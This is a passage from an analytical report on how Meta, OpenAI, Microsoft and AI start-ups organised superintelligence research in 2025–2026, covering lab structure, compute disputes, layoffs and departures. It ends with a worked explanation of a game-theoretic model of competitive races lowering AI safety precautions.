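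The scientific disagreement is more fundamental. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun has long argued that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things, so a larger language model will still be poor at understanding the physical world and planning in it. He prefers "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. If he is right, TBD Lab could build excellent products without ever reaching superintelligence.

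On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He was responding to an Anthropic researcher who claimed to have used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be strong evidence against predictions that language models would stall early. It would be weaker evidence against LeCun's argument about the physical world, because a mathematical proof can be written entirely in text and symbols.

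Both men have a financial interest in the answer, since LeCun has a company to promote and Wang runs a laboratory that trains language models. Muse Spark and its successors cannot settle the question either, because they show that Meta can build competitive language models, which is consistent with LeCun's argument.

Even a company that expects language models to succeed also has a practical reason to keep researchers like LeCun. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had put all its best ideas into Llama 3 and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline" of research for the model after it. Llama 4 was therefore behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that saves computing power by running only part of a model at a time. On this account, Llama 4 failed partly because too few people were exploring approaches that weren't yet useful. Cutting FAIR and losing LeCun made it riskier to depend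 on TBD Lab for the next idea of this kind, although the lab's recruits could do exploratory work themselves.

### Who controlled the lab and its chips

According to the Financial Express, the Financial Times reported that Wang had also complained privately that Zuckerberg's hands-on management was too restrictive and kept teams from moving quickly and experimenting. Because these were private remarks relayed by unnamed people, they may reflect only temporary frustration. But the complaint is plausible, because both men have offices inside the lab's secure area.

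Zuckerberg's involvement also gave Wang much of his power. Báo Mới's *Tỷ phú 29 tuổi sáng giá trên đường đua* cites a former Meta leader who said the company has many long-standing interest groups but that people make way for Wang because he has Zuckerberg's attention and support. If Zuckerberg had kept his distance, Wang would have had more freedom inside the lab but less power to win a dispute with Cox or Bosworth.

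In January 2026 Meta set up Meta Compute to plan how the company obtains, manages and allocates computing capacity over the long term. Its leaders were Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, and Daniel Gross, a vice president of product, according to News India Times (2026). Wang was not one of them. This arrangement lets Meta weigh the lab's requests against those of the advertising and product teams, which is sensible when they all want the same chips. It also leaves the lab dependent on executives outside it for computing capacity, the resource it needs most.

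Meta does not publish how it divides its chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lab has lost any this way. On 11 November 2026 Janardhan told staff that he would step down and that Dave Brown, who had come from Amazon earlier in the year, would take over infrastructure. Janardhan wrote that the next phase was about turning Meta's scale into "greater speed for our product teams" as well as a lasting advantage. He mentioned no other teams, though that does not prove research will get fewer chips.

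In March Zuckerberg created an applied engineering unit, which became known as Applied AI. Maher Saba, a Reality Labs executive, leads it and reports to Bosworth. The New York Times and Business Insider reported that several engineering teams were moving there from Wang's organisation, including people who worked on infrastructure, training data and Avocado, the project that produced Muse Spark. The purpose was to turn research into product features faster.

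Some people read the change as a demotion for Wang, because engineers he had overseen would now work for an executive who disagreed with him about priorities. People familiar with the matter denied this, telling reporters that Meta meant to improve cooperation between teams. The denial seems fairly credible in hindsight. In June a Meta statement credited him with building "one of the strongest research teams in the industry", and by October people close to Meta's AI work were naming him as a possible successor to Zuckerberg. Such speculation is weak evidence, but people would be unlikely to suggest someone the company had sidelined. Wang also prefers small teams, so he may not have minded losing a large engineering staff as long as it still did the work his researchers needed.

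### Who built Muse Spark

After Muse Spark came out, Wang suggested that the team had developed it "from scratch", which annoyed some of the people who had worked on Llama. The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Muse Spark used some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. TBD Lab had tried to develop an entirely new codebase for training models but ran into difficulties. The lab also used some open models from other companies, including Chinese ones, in training.

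Wang's phrase "from scratch" might still be true in a narrow sense, because a team can use old code to train a new model without reusing an older model's weights. But few employees would take it that way, especially those who had written the old code and then watched Meta break up their group.

Meta is deciding whom to keep, so it matters who gets credit for Muse Spark. If executives believe that 100 newcomers built it alone, they may conclude that Meta can do without the older teams. But if those teams' code and data were essential, cutting the teams could make the next model harder to build.

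Meta shared credit more widely when it released Muse Wonder in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) still described "rebuilding our stack from first principles", but it also credited "the work of teams across Meta" for the model. The lab's core group had fewer than 200 people, probably closer to 100, and relied on a much larger engineering, infrastructure and product staff, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026). TBD Lab had its own decision-makers and restricted access to its offices, but people outside the lab did much of the work on its models.

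### Layoffs, reassignments and protests

In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned to run much of the rest of Meta with smaller teams as well. Reuters later revealed the plan, which Meta called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, would do much of the daily work. Pods of three to five people would replace teams of 10 to 20, and executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Meta would lay people off in May and November.

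One planning document described the remaining staff as "talent-dense", which was also Wang's argument for a small research lab. The idea may not have come from him, because executives had also been studying AI start-ups in Asia. Relying on a small, talented group was much riskier for teams that keep existing services running. TBD Lab could choose its members one by one and start something new, while a pod would inherit the work of a team that had just lost most of its members. Gergely pointed out that when three people in a team of five are away, the other two have to do everything.

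In April Meta started recording its American employees' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements, along with occasional screenshots, to teach AI agents to use computers as people do. In a memo, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Many staff concluded that Meta was using them to train their own replacements, and more than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme.

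Zuckerberg defended it by saying that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things". He gave a similar reason for assigning Meta's engineers to write puzzles and coding problems for training AI. In a leaked recording of an April meeting, he said the engineers were significantly more intelligent than outside contractors, The Free Press Journal reported. This makes some sense, because a difficult coding problem with a reliable answer is useful training data and takes a good engineer to write, but Meta also lost the work that engineer had been doing before.

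On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce, and in the same week moved 7,000 others into AI roles, according to Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Applied AI grew to about 6,500 people. Engineers there said they had to join the unit or leave Meta, and some called themselves "draftees", according to Raw Story's summary of WIRED's reporting, *'Gulag': Revolt ignites against Mark Zuckerberg inside Meta's massive AI unit*. In June an employee interrupted a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an executive. Even Bosworth, to whom the unit reported, called the reorganisation "atrocious", according to Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026).

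Meta paused the recording programme on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data had become accessible to all staff. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly and that it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards. Because the pause followed both the data exposure and the petition, it is hard to tell how much the protest alone would have influenced Zuckerberg.

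The layoffs saved little compared with what Meta was spending on AI. Assuming for illustration that each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year, Meta would save $3.2 billion, or a little over 2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. The savings would continue each year, and investors like companies to control costs. But even if Meta had cut twice as many jobs, it would have needed other money to pay for nearly all of its data centres.

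Other teams also had to cover for the engineers they had lost. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs. He spoke to teams whose most knowledgeable engineers had left for data labelling. In June, attackers used Meta's new AI support tool to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant Obama White House page. Gergely plausibly links such failures to the upheaval, but he does not show that the missing engineers would have prevented them.

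Reuters obtained internal figures that suggest the AI tools were also less useful than Meta had hoped. Code changes to internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. Much of the new internal code may still prove useful, because better internal tools can take time to benefit users. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, about as fast as the changes that reached users. The time staff spent on incidents rose 70%, so each one took about a fifth more work on average. This may be because experienced people had left, or because the incidents were harder to resolve.

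In Meta's internal survey, the share of employees with favourable views fell from 74% to 55%. At a meeting on 2 July, Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He expected them to improve within three to six months.

He had already called off planning for the second round of layoffs on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round began. Some reports say he did so because the agents had disappointed him, but Reuters could not establish his reason. The staff revolt and investors' doubts may also explain the decision. His admission in July came six weeks later, though he may already have seen the same problem in May.

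Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce or carry out every scenario, and that the scenarios had always included moving people to other jobs. Zuckerberg acknowledged in a memo that the changes had caused distress, and said he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. This did not rule out smaller cuts or layoffs in 2027, so staff still had reason to worry. Meta let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

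Blaming TBD Lab for all of this would be unfair. Its researchers did not need Meta to shrink its product teams, and Project OT came from the company's senior executives. TBD Lab is more closely connected to Applied AI, because thousands of engineers there were producing data to train and test AI models.

### Whether separation worked

Wang admitted that Muse Spark, the lab's first release, was behind its competitors in coding, and several employees said that colleagues who tried it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. One former AI employee told the Financial Times that Wang and Zuckerberg had set "a pretty low bar" for the model. In July Meta released an image model, a video model and Muse Spark 1.1. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 favourably with older OpenAI and Anthropic models but did not say how it performed against their latest ones (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest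 update of AI model Muse Spark*).

Muse Wonder, released on 12 October, was much stronger. Its larger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Muse Wonder Full beat Opus 5.5 and Astra on a test of long software projects but lost to both on Terminal-Bench, another coding test. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models* reported that it also trailed them on health questions.

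At first, Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding product, which made it harder for outsiders to examine. The ordinary version, which developers could use more freely, scored 52. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing platform Arena, said that Meta was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but that it had made enormous progress and Wang deserved all the credit.

This was a remarkable recovery for Meta, which had been in serious trouble with Llama 4 eighteen months earlier. It is much less clear that Meta succeeded because it separated its star researchers from everyone else.

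When the lab became separate, it also gained new researchers and close attention from Zuckerberg, and capital spending nearly doubled. Meta says that Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than Muse Spark 1.3 because it builds on a larger, stronger base model (the model before developers train it for particular tasks). Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. If the size of the base model explains much of the improvement, the people who built and ran the data centre deserve much of the credit, and most of them worked outside TBD Lab.

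Google did the opposite in 2023, when it merged its two AI laboratories and brought the researchers closer to its products. Its latest model scored slightly lower than Muse Wonder Full in October 2026, but Google had been ahead of Meta for most of the previous three years. The two companies have different staff, data and budgets, so comparing them cannot show which structure is better.

The best argument for separation is that it protected the training schedule. Without separation, Cox and Bosworth might have persuaded the model builders to work on feeds and advertising in the autumn of 2025, when a delay would have hurt Meta most. Zuckerberg could also have prevented this by telling everyone that the frontier model came first, but a group with its own leader and offices needs fewer such orders and gets fewer requests from product managers.

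The Muse assistant's early popularity is some evidence for Bosworth's side. Meta released it on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, making it the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. It became popular without Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, which came out a month later and which Meta was then still only planning to add to the app. But downloads do not show how many people kept using the assistant, and Meta can promote a new app to billions of existing users.

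Meta has information that would help settle the question, such as how much computing power each Muse model needed to reach a given score, compared with Llama 4. If the new models needed far less, the lab's people and methods probably made the difference. If they needed about as much computing power, chips would explain more of the improvement. It would also help to know how much of the code and data behind Muse Wonder came from outside the lab, and how long product teams waited for a version they could use.

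The harm is just as hard to measure from outside. Meta could consider the separation worthwhile if it mostly caused hurt feelings. But if it drove away people who understood the company's systems or would have found the next important technique, the damage might not appear until Meta's models in 2027 or 2028.

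## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2025 to 2026: the same conflict under other structures

OpenAI and Microsoft also say they are building superintelligence, but neither organised the work as Meta did, where Mark Zuckerberg put a few highly paid researchers in a closed lab. Comparing them with Meta helps to separate the effects of the ambition from the effects of that decision. At Meta, product executives wanted the model builders to do more for feeds and advertising, while at OpenAI, researchers complained in early 2026 that ChatGPT was taking computing power away from longer-term work.

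### ChatGPT comes first at OpenAI

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. ChatGPT had 800 million users, but OpenAI still had to convince investors that it would earn enough to justify its $500 billion valuation.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The article relied on ten current and former employees and also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

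Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who worked on anything other than language models, or granted too little to test an idea. A small grant can be as useless as a refusal, because some training methods might show their advantage only in large models. If a method needs a model trained on 1,000 chips for a month, an experiment with 100 chips for a month can't show whether it works.

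The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image models, also felt neglected because their work mattered less to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee recalled feeling "like a second-class citizen" compared with colleagues on the main projects.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that most of OpenAI's compute and investment still went to long-term, foundational research, including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He added that releasing products gives researchers faster feedback.

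Chen may be right about the total without answering the complaint. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for research, with 55,000 of those going to language models. Most of its compute goes to research, but everyone who wants to try something else has to share 5,000 chips. Chen didn't give this breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how close the example is to OpenAI's real figures.

It is also unclear how much of the compute shortage came from ChatGPT. Better language models improve ChatGPT, but OpenAI's leaders also expect them to lead to much more advanced AI, and Chen spoke of a research plan "towards an automated researcher". OpenAI might have concentrated its chips on language models even without a chatbot to sell. In 2023 and 2024, well before the code red, its leaders had also refused many of the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute.

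Some investors thought OpenAI had its priorities right. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at Leonis Capital, told the Financial Times that asking whether OpenAI had the best model was "the wrong question". She thought the habits of ChatGPT's users protected the company better than its research did. Andrew Bosworth made a similar argument at Meta. If they are right, moving chips to ChatGPT was good business, but researchers who had joined OpenAI to work on something new could still be unhappy about it.

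### Why Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left

Jerry Tworek's case is the strongest evidence for the complaint about compute, because he had been very successful with language models himself. The technology publication Core Memory reported that he joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he helped build GPT-4 and ChatGPT, then ran the team behind o1 and o3, models that reason through a problem before answering.

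Tworek wanted to work on continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Developers now do most of a model's training before release, and further training can damage its older skills. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

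People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. As chief scientist, Pachocki had to turn down some proposals, and he might have refused this one even if OpenAI had no products to sell. The argument resembles Yann LeCun's with Alexandr Wang at Meta, in which a senior researcher also wanted to pursue something other than the company's main method. But o1 also grew out of a research project, first called Q* and then Strawberry, so OpenAI had good reason to take Tworek's next idea seriously.

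Tworek later said the problem went beyond OpenAI. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he blamed fierce competition to build the best model, and organisation charts that make it hard for teams to work together on anything unusual. He also thought researchers were now paid so much that they avoided risky projects for fear of losing their jobs. If so, the enormous pay offers of 2025 may have made research more cautious across the industry. High pay can also make researchers less cautious, because someone who has already earned a fortune can afford to leave, as Tworek did.

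Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said she had been given the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. On this account, her problem came from how people used ChatGPT, and a bigger share of OpenAI's chips would not have solved it.

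The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, about three months before the code red. In a parting message, he wrote that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could hurt the economy, and that at least two members of the team had left partly for this reason (quoted in beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, 2025). Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at the research organisation METR.

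The Financial Times attributed all three departures to the same change of strategy, but only Tworek's clearly involved compute for research. Cunningham complained about what he could publish, and Vallone about the task itself. Their cases suggest that OpenAI's commercial success made some research jobs harder to do well, but they add little to the evidence that ChatGPT was taking chips from long-term research.

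### Microsoft's contract and its new team

Until autumn 2025, Microsoft left most of this argument to OpenAI, because the contract between the two companies barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman worked under this restriction from March 2024, when he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business, including the Copilot assistant. Most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, came with him.

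The contract's cap on Microsoft's models limited the computation used to train them, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Training computation grows with both the model's size and the amount of training data, so Microsoft could build small or medium-sized models, but not one large enough to replace OpenAI's best. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

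A new agreement in October 2025 removed the ban. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Microsoft also received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in OpenAI's commercial arm and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

On 6 November Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. Its chief scientist was Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection. Microsoft had already hired researchers for the team from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman said it would take several years for Microsoft to become fully self-sufficient. He told Goldman and Kahn that in the meantime the company had a "best-of-both environment" in which it could build its own models and still work closely with OpenAI.

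### Promotion or demotion

On 17 March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took Copilot away from Suleyman. He merged the consumer and business versions under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had been leading the consumer version within Microsoft AI. Suleyman kept the work on frontier models and superintelligence. Andreou would now report directly to Nadella, as Suleyman continued to do.

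This could be seen as a promotion. Nadella wrote to staff that Microsoft was "doubling down on our superintelligence mission". In *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot*, Oreskovic (2026) thought the change showed that the company was increasingly serious about building its own models. Suleyman told staff he could now commit fully to superintelligence.

Nadella had once argued that AI models would become commodities. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* suggested that the change was a response to Anthropic and other developers building agents that work inside other companies' software. Microsoft had itself adapted Anthropic's technology for an agent of its own. If a competitor's model controlled the work done in Excel and Windows, Microsoft could lose control of an important part of its own software. On this view, Suleyman kept the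 more important half of his old job.

The same facts also fit a demotion. Microsoft had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI products, and one of his executives now ran them. GeekWire described Suleyman's role as "narrowing" and reported that Copilot was in a weak position. Statcounter estimated that Copilot had a low single-digit share of chatbot use worldwide, far behind ChatGPT. Nadella had told engineering managers that Copilot's connections to Gmail and Outlook "don't really work".

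GeekWire also reported that only about 3% of users of Microsoft's office software paid for its Copilot. This figure reflects less on Suleyman, because it covers the business version, and he ran the consumer version.

Nadella may have had both reasons, since a single move can take a manager off a weak product and give an important project a leader. It is hard to argue that he had sidelined Suleyman, because in August and September Microsoft used about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days to train Suleyman's next large model. A company is unlikely to commit that much computing power to a project it doesn't care about.

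Suleyman took on commercial targets along with the chips. In his memo, Nadella asked for models with "real product impact" and lower costs, as well as research breakthroughs. Wang had resisted similar demands at Meta until his lab caught up.

Microsoft kept changing who ran Copilot. By October 2026, Charles Lamanna was running Office and Copilot, and people inside the company were discussing him as a possible successor to Nadella, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post relaying reporting by The Information. In November, Business Today's *Microsoft data shows Claude struggling to catch up with Copilot in Office* described Lamanna and Andreou as sharing oversight of Copilot.

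Lamanna had risen partly by proposing in 2025 that Microsoft pay Anthropic for models to improve Copilot. "At the time, that was heresy," he said. His rise suggests that buying a competitor's model could help an executive's career at Microsoft at least as much as building one.

### What Microsoft built and what it still buys

Microsoft AI released seven models in June 2026. The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model. Microsoft had trained some earlier models on the output of stronger OpenAI models, a method called distillation, but it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without copying another company's model. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that the company was also "building a superintelligence lab" for long-term self-sufficiency.

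In Microsoft's own tests, MAI-Thinking-1 solved 97.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reported that the model did worse than competing models on graduate-level science and on coding tasks that require a model to act on its own, and that nobody outside Microsoft had yet published an evaluation.

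For much of the year Suleyman presented second place as an advantage. In *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026), he said there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use early versions of other companies' best models. Albergotti suspected that Suleyman would rather be leading.

*Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) reports that in July Suleyman argued for small, cheap models that each specialise in one field. By his account, one such model for cybersecurity beat Anthropic's Mythos on a benchmark by 12 percentage points at half the cost. But it did so as part of a system that passed hard tasks to OpenAI's models. The strategy fits his earlier preference for superintelligence in separate fields, such as medicine. A company that couldn't yet match the best general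 models might also choose it.

On 15 October, after Microsoft had finished the main stage of training for MAI-Base-2, its largest model so far, Suleyman told employees that it was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He said Microsoft had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relayed a report by Business Insider. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, pointed out that Microsoft gave no release date and published no benchmarks. OpenAI had released a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

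In November Suleyman reported that his new base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's perplexity test, where lower scores are better. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8. According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), Suleyman described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a weaker claim than the one he made in October, though he may have been referring to different tests. If the score is accurate, Microsoft had come much closer to OpenAI within about a year of the ban ending, but a good base model doesn't always become a good product.

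Microsoft AI announced seven more models on 17 November, mostly for specific jobs such as coding, security and images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claimed that its new coding model reached 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model. A year after its founding, the superintelligence team had released a range of cheap and useful models, but its most ambitious one was not among them.

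Microsoft also still depended on other companies, though less than before. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that in July Microsoft began using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in products including Excel, Outlook and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to People Matters' *Microsoft and Meta push employees towards in-house AI tools over Anthropic's Claude*, Microsoft had planned to spend at least $1 billion on Anthropic's technology in 2026, then cut that estimate by more than a third.

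By October, Copilot was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Even one of Microsoft's own November releases, a model that makes quick decisions inside other software, was built on Google's Gemma 4 (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*).

This reliance on outsiders may help explain why the reports about Microsoft describe no open fight between researchers and product staff. If Suleyman's team is late with a model, the people who run Copilot can use one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chris Cox had no such alternative at Meta because he wanted a model trained on Instagram and Facebook data, which he could hardly give to a competitor. But Suleyman's team is also new, and Microsoft's employees may have talked to reporters less.

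### Thinking Machines Lab and xAI

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, lost researchers even though it did not have to divide its chips between research and a popular chatbot. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and by January 2026 it had released one product, Tinker, a tool for adapting openly available language models.

On 14 January OpenAI announced that it had rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Mira Murati's start-up, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites reports from the next day that at least two more researchers were leaving. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had gone to Meta a few months earlier.

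The two companies disagree about how Zoph left. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Neither company responded on the record to Kahn and Goldman.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines employees thought money was the main reason for the departures, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Shares in a start-up may one day be worth a fortune, but Google and Meta can offer shares that employees can sell within months. Kahn and Goldman also suggested that Thinking Machines might have trouble getting enough chips. It could use nearly all its chips for research, but established companies buy far more chips, and Nvidia gives them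 priority.

The same former researcher said that some of the start-up's staff had been frustrated because it was unclear what products the company would make, although it had recently dealt with this. When Zoph's group returned to OpenAI, it went to work for Simo rather than Chen, the head of research, which may mean that its members wanted to build products. Tworek's complaint was nearly the opposite of the start-up staff's. He had left OpenAI nine days before the announcement because he found it too hard to do risky research there.

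Safe Superintelligence Inc., which lost Daniel Gross to Meta, had not released a model by January 2026. Researchers at a company without products can work without pressure from customers, but a richer competitor can still try to hire them.

Half of xAI's founders had also left by February 2026, although the company had its own chatbot, Grok, and Elon Musk's money and fame. Their departures suggest that an established product was not enough to keep them, though founders who already own valuable shares may have less to lose by leaving than ordinary staff.

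### What the comparison suggests

Microsoft set itself the same goal as Meta and OpenAI, but no comparable dispute became public, so announcing the goal is probably not enough to cause one. OpenAI's researchers complained even though OpenAI had no closed laboratory like Meta's, so these disputes can happen without one.

The disputes at Meta and OpenAI were worst where one group needed something that only another group in the same company could provide. Cox needed Wang's team to train on his data, and Tworek needed OpenAI's executives to approve his compute. The ambition to build superintelligence makes such disputes harder to settle because frontier models need so many chips. A company that wanted only a good chatbot could stop at a smaller model and have chips left over for other projects.

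All of these companies want to build extremely capable AI, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without that ambition. A better test would include a large AI developer with no such goal. Ordinary technology companies also argue about research budgets and lose staff to better-paying competitors, so some of these conflicts would probably have happened anyway.

| Structure | Who complained | About what | Who left |
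|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lab inside a larger company: Meta's TBD Lab | Product executives, the lab's own leader, and staff elsewhere in Meta | Whether models should serve feeds and advertising first; Zuckerberg's close control; layoffs, forced transfers and credit for Muse Spark | Yann LeCun from the wider division; Ethan Knight, Ruoming Pang and Andrew Tulloch from among the star recruits |
| Separate lab inside a larger company: Microsoft's superintelligence team | Nadella and Copilot's customers; no reported revolt by researchers | Copilot's quality | Suleyman lost Copilot but stayed to build models |
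| Research and products in one company: OpenAI | Researchers outside the main language model work; an economist | Refused compute; limits on publishing; an "impossible" task | Jerry Tworek, Andrea Vallone, Tom Cunningham |
| Lab with few products: Thinking Machines Lab | Some staff, according to a former OpenAI researcher | Unclear product plans, with better pay available elsewhere | Andrew Tulloch, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and at least two others |

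## How competitive pressure can change a safety decision

Disputes over chips and launch dates matter to the public mainly if they make an AI company less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives one simple theory of how competition could have that effect. It models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

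### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's fear in 2017 of an "AGI dictatorship" would correspond to a high e.

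Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the second team has to go slightly below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

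The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same limit.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to take more risk to win. At 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With the same lead and e = 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. The second team could win only by accepting a 20% risk of disaster, and it minds the leader's success too little for that to be worthwhile.

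The second team never overtakes the first in either case, but the threat of being overtaken determines how safe the winner's AI is. Competition can therefore make a company's AI more dangerous even if the company is well ahead and stays ahead.

### More rivals and more information

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the model's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. The 2013 report recommends encouraging teams to merge, as Google's two laboratories did ten years later. The founding of Anthropic and xAI increased the number of teams. But the model gives every team the same e and the same willingness to cut corners, whereas Anthropic's founders thought they would be more careful than the others.

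The chance of disaster in the model's two-team example falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. A team has a strong reason to cut precautions when it knows the race is close, and less reason when a close race is only one possibility among many.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, provided that capability matters much more than cutting precautions, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

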